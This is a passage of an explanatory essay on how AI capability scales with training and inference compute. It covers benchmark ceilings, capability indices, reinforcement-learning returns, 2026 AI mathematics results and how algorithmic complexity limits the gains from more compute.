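Much of this decline comes from the test's ceiling. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve, anchored it to two models (Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1), and had it level off near 95 percent. The curve reaches 90 percent at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which leaves about five points for all future models to gain. Any such curve must flatten near its ceiling, whether or not the models keep improving. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the DeepMind formula this number applies to model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15.

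By Shukla's own figures, going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy takes 5.6 times the compute but halves the number of wrong answers. If each question were a step in a longer task, this would double the length of task the model could finish, from about 7 steps to 14. Past some point, the remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the test itself. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the problems in the main tiers of its own mathematics benchmark, and that scores rose after it corrected them.

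Shukla's result shows that someone who only needs answers to questions like those in MMLU-Pro has little to gain from a much bigger model. To find out whether models are still improving in general, researchers need a scale that can measure progress even after scores on any one test approach the maximum.

### Two longer scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses a statistical model like those examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A system rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable systems do badly on it. Harder benchmarks can therefore replace easy ones on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*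 says each system needs at least four scores from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. According to Globaia, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in mid-September 2026 with 166, almost exactly on the trend. These gains came well after the best models had begun to cluster near the top of MMLU-Pro, so reaching that test's ceiling did not mean that AI in general had stopped improving.

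The index has become less precise at the top. The 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, a gap equal to about half a year of progress at the current pace. The range for o3, which led the index in April 2025, is about half as wide. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so old scores can move by a few points. A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

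METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time people take, and defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that time horizons grew 40 percent faster from October 2024. That speedup would shorten a doubling time of seven months to about five.

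A time horizon of several days is hard to measure because it requires tasks that take people even longer, and these are expensive to build and time. If a model completes nearly all the available tasks, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the longest of them. A success rate of one half is also too low for many uses. Under the simple formula above, if a model completes 69-step tasks half the time, the longest task it completes 99 percent of the time has only one step.

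### How much of the progress comes from compute?

Neither scale shows how much compute contributed. Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea, because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. In Epoch AI's data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points on the ECI, and going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gains may not be shrinking. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it.

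Such gains come from better algorithms, data and training, which raise algorithmic efficiency. In a February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviews estimates of how fast that efficiency rises. In 2024, he and his colleagues estimated that it tripled each year, counting pretraining alone. With later data, the uncertainty range for that estimate is 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho now thinks 10 times a year is more likely once all training is included, with a range of 2 to 50.

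Some estimates of how fast others can catch up are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) tracks how the least training compute needed to reach each of a series of fixed ability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of almost 60 per year on a weighted average, and 16 at the median. Results for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000, because a few unusual models can set the trend. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figure, but without them the average was still 44 and the median still 16. Scher's own overall estimate is 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

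Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, because developers who follow know that the result is possible and can train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of its larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability but does not by itself create a better model than the one it copies. Newer models may also look more efficient because developers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because they use more compute for each answer. A 60-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed to match old models therefore doesn't mean that the effective compute behind the best models grows that fast.

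Better data may account for most of the gain in efficiency. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to better data (a factor of 8), cheaper hardware (6), better learning algorithms (5) and fitting the software to the chips (2.5). The split is guesswork, but it would be hard to explain the saving by algorithms alone.

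The full benefit of some improvements also appears only at large scale. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss, and at 3×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extended to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the results give a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. The experiments went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so this is a very long extrapolation.

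If the extrapolation is even roughly right, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms comes from a few old inventions whose benefits appeared later, and only because developers' compute kept growing. Estimates of effective compute, which multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, would then treat the two as more separate than they are. With a fixed stock of chips, this part of the efficiency gain would stop. Gains from better data might continue, and Ho thinks they better explain why models improved during 2025 even though training compute grew little.

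## What does extra computing at the time of use buy?

Giving a finished model more compute for each question usually improves its answers. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, a hundredfold increase has typically raised reasoning models' scores from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of this extra compute recurs with every question. Some methods work only where people or software can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

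### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use extra computing at the time of use is to let the model reason for longer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing out its reasoning lets it do more before it answers. It can also reread its intermediate results and correct them. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An OpenAI researcher, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that o1 thought for seconds, the company's Deep Research tool for minutes and the new model for hours.

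Developers can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. Google's Deep Think, which reached the same standard that summer, explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, according to a company statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

A program can also use extra computing to search through the possible steps of a solution. A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and spends its time on the most promising lines. A program looking for a proof can search through partial proofs the same way, but it has to score them, which may be harder than checking a finished proof.

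Finally, developers can run a team of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code interpreter. The agents can divide up a problem and share partial results, so that one can build on what another has found.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

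| Attempts | Chance of a right answer if *p* = 1% | Chance of a right answer if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

When the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds is small, the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to *p*. A better model that raises *p* from 0.01 percent to 1 percent therefore cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100, if each attempt uses the same amount.

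The 63 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in a hundred attempts is useful only if someone can identify that answer. Picking one at random gives a 1 percent chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. Picking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones, a hundred attempts produce, on average, about one right answer and one wrong answer that pass. An accepted answer is then right only about half the time, and making more attempts doesn't improve that.

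Proofs written in ordinary prose are hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems. It first thought its second proof was probably correct, but later concluded that the proof was wrong (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*, 2026). Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, removes most of this difficulty. Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the cost of such checking has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

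The formula also assumes that the model has some chance on every problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the open model Qwen3-14B up to 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in a set called BoxNet. It solved 3.8 percent of them on a single attempt. If it had had a 3.8 percent chance on every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 34 percent. Its chance on most of the other puzzles must have been tiny, so a few thousand more attempts would have helped little.

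### Early measurements

In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and varied how much they searched before each move. A program with less training could match a better-trained one by searching more. Making up for a tenfold cut in training took about fifteen times as much search.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how much language models gain from repeated attempts at the same problem. An open model fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts. Automatic tests identified the successful fixes. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent. On tasks without an automatic check, the accuracy of answers chosen by voting or learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

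OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one plotted against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for each answer. In both, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale. The charts led developers to scale inference compute as well as training compute, and they later became the main evidence in a dispute about whether training or inference compute is the better investment.

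### How reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of this training. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer and writes 16 solutions. A program scores each solution, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

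The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If solutions that include a check or a second approach are right more often, training makes such steps more common, and solutions tend to grow longer. They can grow so long that training becomes unstable, so Khatri and colleagues cut off the reasoning, usually at 12,288 tokens.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every solution is wrong, because every score then equals the average. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 contain a right solution. This kind of training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time, which raises the question of whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

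Cheng and colleagues found evidence of both. They trained Qwen3-14B and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, the trained models usually solved more problems than the originals on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024. Across 16 answers to the same question, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16. The original may have been able to use some of those approaches too, but only about once in a hundred answers. Where training narrows the range of approaches, it saves compute for a user who wants one answer, but it can reduce the number of problems solved by a user who plans to check a thousand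 attempts.

### Ord's comparison of training and thinking time

Toby Ord argued in two essays of October 2025 that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make use of longer reasoning. The first, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that Ord assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and used it to estimate the model's score with as few tokens as the earlier model used. He credited the improvement over the earlier model at that length to the training itself, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

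| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was about 30 times the length of the earlier model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the improvement to training by comparing the earlier model with the reasoning model in its "no thinking" mode. Ord's method corrects for answers in this mode still being about twice as long. But Ord's analysis covers one pair of models from one company, and the model could not have used the extra length without the training. The split between training and longer reasoning therefore shows the source of the running costs more clearly than the cause of the gain.

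The second essay put a number on the returns to further training. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, started from the two o1 charts, each of which covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute:

1. A hundred times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to about 80 percent.
2. A hundred times the reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to about 66 percent, a slope roughly half as steep.
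3. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take 10,000 times the training, against 100 times the inference.

Ord used a chart from the launch of o3 as a check. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, from early o1 to the finished o3. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times the training, and that o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5 on two other tests. His figure of 10,000 is rounded. Taken literally, the scores he read from the o1 chart imply a factor of about 4,000, and those from the o3 chart imply about 7,000.

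Ord attributes the poor return to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens for a single score. He estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it started from so little compute. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning then take the total from 1.01 to 1.1, then 2, then 11. The first adds 9 percent to training compute and may save two thirds of the tokens in every answer. The third multiplies training compute by 5.5 for a similar benefit. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement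 learning as for pretraining, and Ord thought other companies were close behind.

He concluded that the gains from reinforcement learning that take little compute were nearly over, and that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The millionfold figure has much weaker support. He assumes that 100 times the pretraining is worth 1,000 times the inference, a rate he takes from Jones and Epoch AI, and then squares the 1,000. Jones's own rate in Hex compounds to about 225, which gives about 50,000 when squared. That would still be a huge expense for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

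### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer reasoning, but disputes how long the expense lasts and how poor the returns are.

The reply on expense is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Developers distil large models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on cheaper hardware. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that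 costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

This answers the worry that any one task will stay expensive. It helps less with users who always want the newest abilities, because those are expensive each time they first appear. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in practice, so part of the measured fall in cost may not be real.

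According to the reply, the data on returns are thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord read his slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's estimate would halve the number of tenfold increases in training compute from four to two, so the total increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. The experiments show that the ratio can change, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they give little idea of what it is for the largest models.

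Ord's ratio is best read as a measurement of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, on one kind of mathematics. His point about the starting base does not depend on the slope. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the training cost, scaling it up another tenfold raises the total cost nearly tenfold.

### An S-shaped law

Khatri and colleagues supplied what Ord lacked, a set of controlled experiments with the compute figures attached. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters, and every 100 training steps tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. The share of right answers, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

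*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute, *C*, grows. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the score has made 91 percent of its total gain at ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 99 percent at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint adds about five times as much to the score as the second. Under the power laws of pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

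In their largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely matched the prediction. Such predictions can help a developer decide whether to let a run continue, although this one covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the ten-thousandfold range in Ord's analysis.

Measuring a model's performance ceiling separately from how fast it gets there shows which improvements last. Reducing the time that chips spent idle mostly let the model reach about the same ceiling sooner, while calculating the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

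A ceiling of 0.61 is well below a perfect score, so the levelling off is not just a result of measuring in percentages. But the ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, and a developer who changes any of these gets a new curve. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues give theoretical reasons why a straight line against the logarithm of compute can fit as well over a limited range, and find that how reliably either shape forecasts results depends on the training data and the test. Ord presumed that the straight lines in the o1 charts were the middle of an S-curve. If so, the returns he thought poor would get worse with more compute.

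### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

OpenAI's results in mathematics are the largest public examples of using a lot of computing at inference, and also of how much a better model can achieve without it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time and exchanging messages, proved that a smooth flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

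Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) used the public rates for GPT-6 Astra to price the 300 billion tokens OpenAI spent on all the problems it tried that week at $15 million, of which the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) estimates that the solution cost $2.7 million and took 6.5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about an eight-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but still a very large amount for one answer.

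A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, fully solving 63 percent of them and making partial progress on the rest, such as proving special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can subscribe to, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which is too little for large teams of agents to have produced the typical result.

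| | Navier–Stokes (September) | Average result (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | usually one |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 1 to 20 million (Leech and colleagues) |
| Compute (Binder) | 6.5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.7×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP |
| Cost (Binder) | $2.7 million | $110 |

Binder's figures for an average result come from nine solved problems with usable data. By his estimates, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 24,000 times as much compute as a typical solution.

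The October results are mainly evidence of a better model. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking was an ordinary amount of inference compute, and earlier models given similar amounts had not produced hundreds of such results. The improvement had begun before October. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published around the start of August, put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. This evidence doesn't show whether the improvement came from more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or better methods.

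The Navier–Stokes run is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed several things along the way. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. OpenAI did not report what 100 agents would have achieved on Navier–Stokes with the same help, or what 10,000 agents would have achieved with an older model.

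The Euler result gives a rough comparison. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000, about 176 times as many. So a small team of the new model's agents could already settle a famous question, and the much larger team may have been needed for Navier–Stokes, the harder one. But size alone was not enough. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the remaining Millennium problems, and Euler was the only other solution OpenAI announced from the effort. Those attempts were cut short when the agents moved to Navier–Stokes, so they are weak evidence that the agents could not have solved the other problems.

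Checking was a substantial part of the work in both cases. Binder estimates that writing a proof in Lean cost $940 on average, more than eight times as much as finding it. By October 10, 42 percent of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues, while OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The average also includes some expensive results. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann hypothesis has no counterexamples in a large part of the region where it could fail, and OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure for that paper.

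Counting failed attempts raises the cost per result. If each failure cost as much as Binder's average success, all 4,000 attempts cost about $440,000, or nearly $1,200 for each of the 372 problems with a solution or progress. Whether more attempts would help depends on why the model failed on the rest. If every attempt had a 9.3 percent chance of success, whatever the problem, ten attempts at each problem would bring results on about 62 percent of them. If the model would succeed on the same 372 every time, more attempts would bring no new results.

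## Which problems resist more computing power?

The benefit of extra computing power depends on how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. With some methods, a million times more compute can handle a problem a million times larger, while with others it can handle one that is barely larger. Many problems also need things that compute cannot supply, such as the result of an experiment or an expert's judgement of whether a piece of work is good.

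### Running time

Computer scientists describe a method's running time with a formula based on the size of its input, *n*. A method that compares every pair of items in a list takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so a list ten times longer takes about a hundred times as long. The formula also shows how much larger an input can be when more compute is available. If the time grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>, a million times more compute can handle an input 100 times larger, because 100 is the cube root of a million.

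Some methods try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. Twenty doublings multiply the work by about a million, so a million times more compute lets a method handle only about 20 more choices, whether it could handle 30 before or 300.

| Running time | Largest input after a million times more compute |
|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000,000 times larger |
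| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000 times larger |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 100 times larger |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 20 more |

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Running times are usually stated for the hardest input of a given size, and the inputs people actually have may be much easier. The best-known example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Practical solvers avoid most of this work through conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial choice fails, the solver finds the combination of values that caused the failure and never tries it again.

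In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own proof soon after. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, but only slightly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of *n* until the problem had about 10<sup>77</sup> variables.

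Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the practical solvers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he also suggests that the worst case now matters less in practice. The main open question in his field, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A practical way to solve all such problems quickly would once have been extremely useful, but he thinks AI and other tools now do most of what people wanted from it, except break codes. Codes resist these tools because cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard in ordinary cases as well as the worst ones.

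### Five fields over several decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the effect of computing power on performance in five fields. They collected records of both, going back to 1957 for chess, and fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for | Yearly growth in compute |
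|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

In all five fields, steady gains required exponentially growing compute. In chess, this is because the number of possible lines of play multiplies with every move. If each player always had ten options, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the width of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. Forecasters would like blocks 1 kilometre wide, with more vertical levels and variables. This would take about 2,000 times the compute, or about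 18 years of growth at the pace in the table.

How poor these returns look depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Elo ratings are themselves logarithmic, and a chess program that gains 242 points from ten times the compute would score about 80 percent against its former self. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these described the data about as well. Under either fit, they expect progress in many fields to slow if computing stops getting cheaper.

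It is less certain how much of the progress came from compute alone. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a fitted line includes the effects of anything else that grew alongside compute. The study cites an estimate that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, while IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him. Thompson and colleagues respond to such doubts by pointing to experiments within the fields. American weather forecasters, for example, test whether a bigger computer would help by letting a calculation run longer than usual.

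The evidence is weakest for protein folding and oil. The protein figure rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked gave enough information to work out the compute. The oil figure comes only from BP, because the researchers dropped three other companies for lack of reliable data. It also depends on separating two large, opposing trends. More compute appears to have added about 10 percentage points a year to BP's success rate, while the loss of easy drilling sites took away 14.

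### Forecasting further ahead

A newer study suggests that compute improves weather forecasts less the further ahead they go. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) tested neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Each network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and so on up to ten days. The researchers fitted a power law relating error to training compute at each forecast length. At six hours, the fit was almost perfect and the exponent was furthest from zero. The exponent moved towards zero as the forecasts got longer, so ten times the compute removed a smaller share of the error.

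The older data show a similar pattern. The exponent in the power laws that Thompson and colleagues fitted falls from 0.036 for three-day forecasts to 0.024 for seven-day forecasts. But the networks in the 2026 study trained only on six-hour predictions, which may partly explain their weakness at ten days. Kiefer and colleagues suggest training that gives weight to longer horizons.

Chaos in the atmosphere also limits forecasts, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. If small errors doubled every two days (an invented figure), halving the error in the starting measurements would extend a useful forecast by two days, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about 20. More compute can reduce the errors that come from coarse blocks, but better starting measurements have to come from satellites, balloons and weather stations. Forecasters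 also use compute to run the same model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting points, which shows how uncertain a forecast is but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

### How a better method changes the exponent

The schoolbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Using more chips doesn't change the exponent, but a new method can lower it. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that the exponent fell to 2.807 in 1969, 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371177 in August 2026, when Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer set the record. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a method two months later with an exponent just above 2.25. A million times more compute can handle an *n* 100 times larger with an exponent of 3, and about 460 times larger with an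 exponent of 2.25.

The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two widely believed hypotheses. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and a well-known method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Theorists had widely believed that no method could lower either exponent at all, but the paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. The new method multiplies long, thin matrices and skips most of the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries of the answer.

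The table shows what these changes would save for an input of size one million, if each step of the new method took as long as a step of the old one.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Saving at *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2.371177 | just above 2.25 | about 5 times fewer steps |
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% |

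For the 3SUM method to halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. In practice the method could save even less, or be slower, because these formulas leave out constant factors and a complicated method may do far more work per step. The results matter because theorists had tied many other problems to the two hypotheses. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) counts around 15 to 20 for each hypothesis, all of which would be as hard as the original problem. The new methods speed up those problems too, and nobody now knows how far the exponents can fall.

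These discoveries show that compute spent on running an AI model can produce a better algorithm. The new algorithm may have a lower exponent, which giving the old one more compute could never achieve. So far the gains have ranged from negligible to substantial in theory, and the amount of compute spent does not predict how large they will be.

### The factoring records of September 2026

The factoring records of September 2026 came from better use of hardware with an existing method. RSA encryption is secure because it is hard to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Trial division, the simplest method, takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps for a number *n* bits long, according to *quadratic sieve*, a programmer's account of factoring on a graphics card. A million times more compute would let it handle numbers 40 bits longer. The best method known for large numbers on ordinary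 computers is the general number field sieve, whose running time for a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>)

By this formula, a million times more compute would take the sieve from 896 bits to about 1,480, a gain of nearly 600 bits instead of 40.

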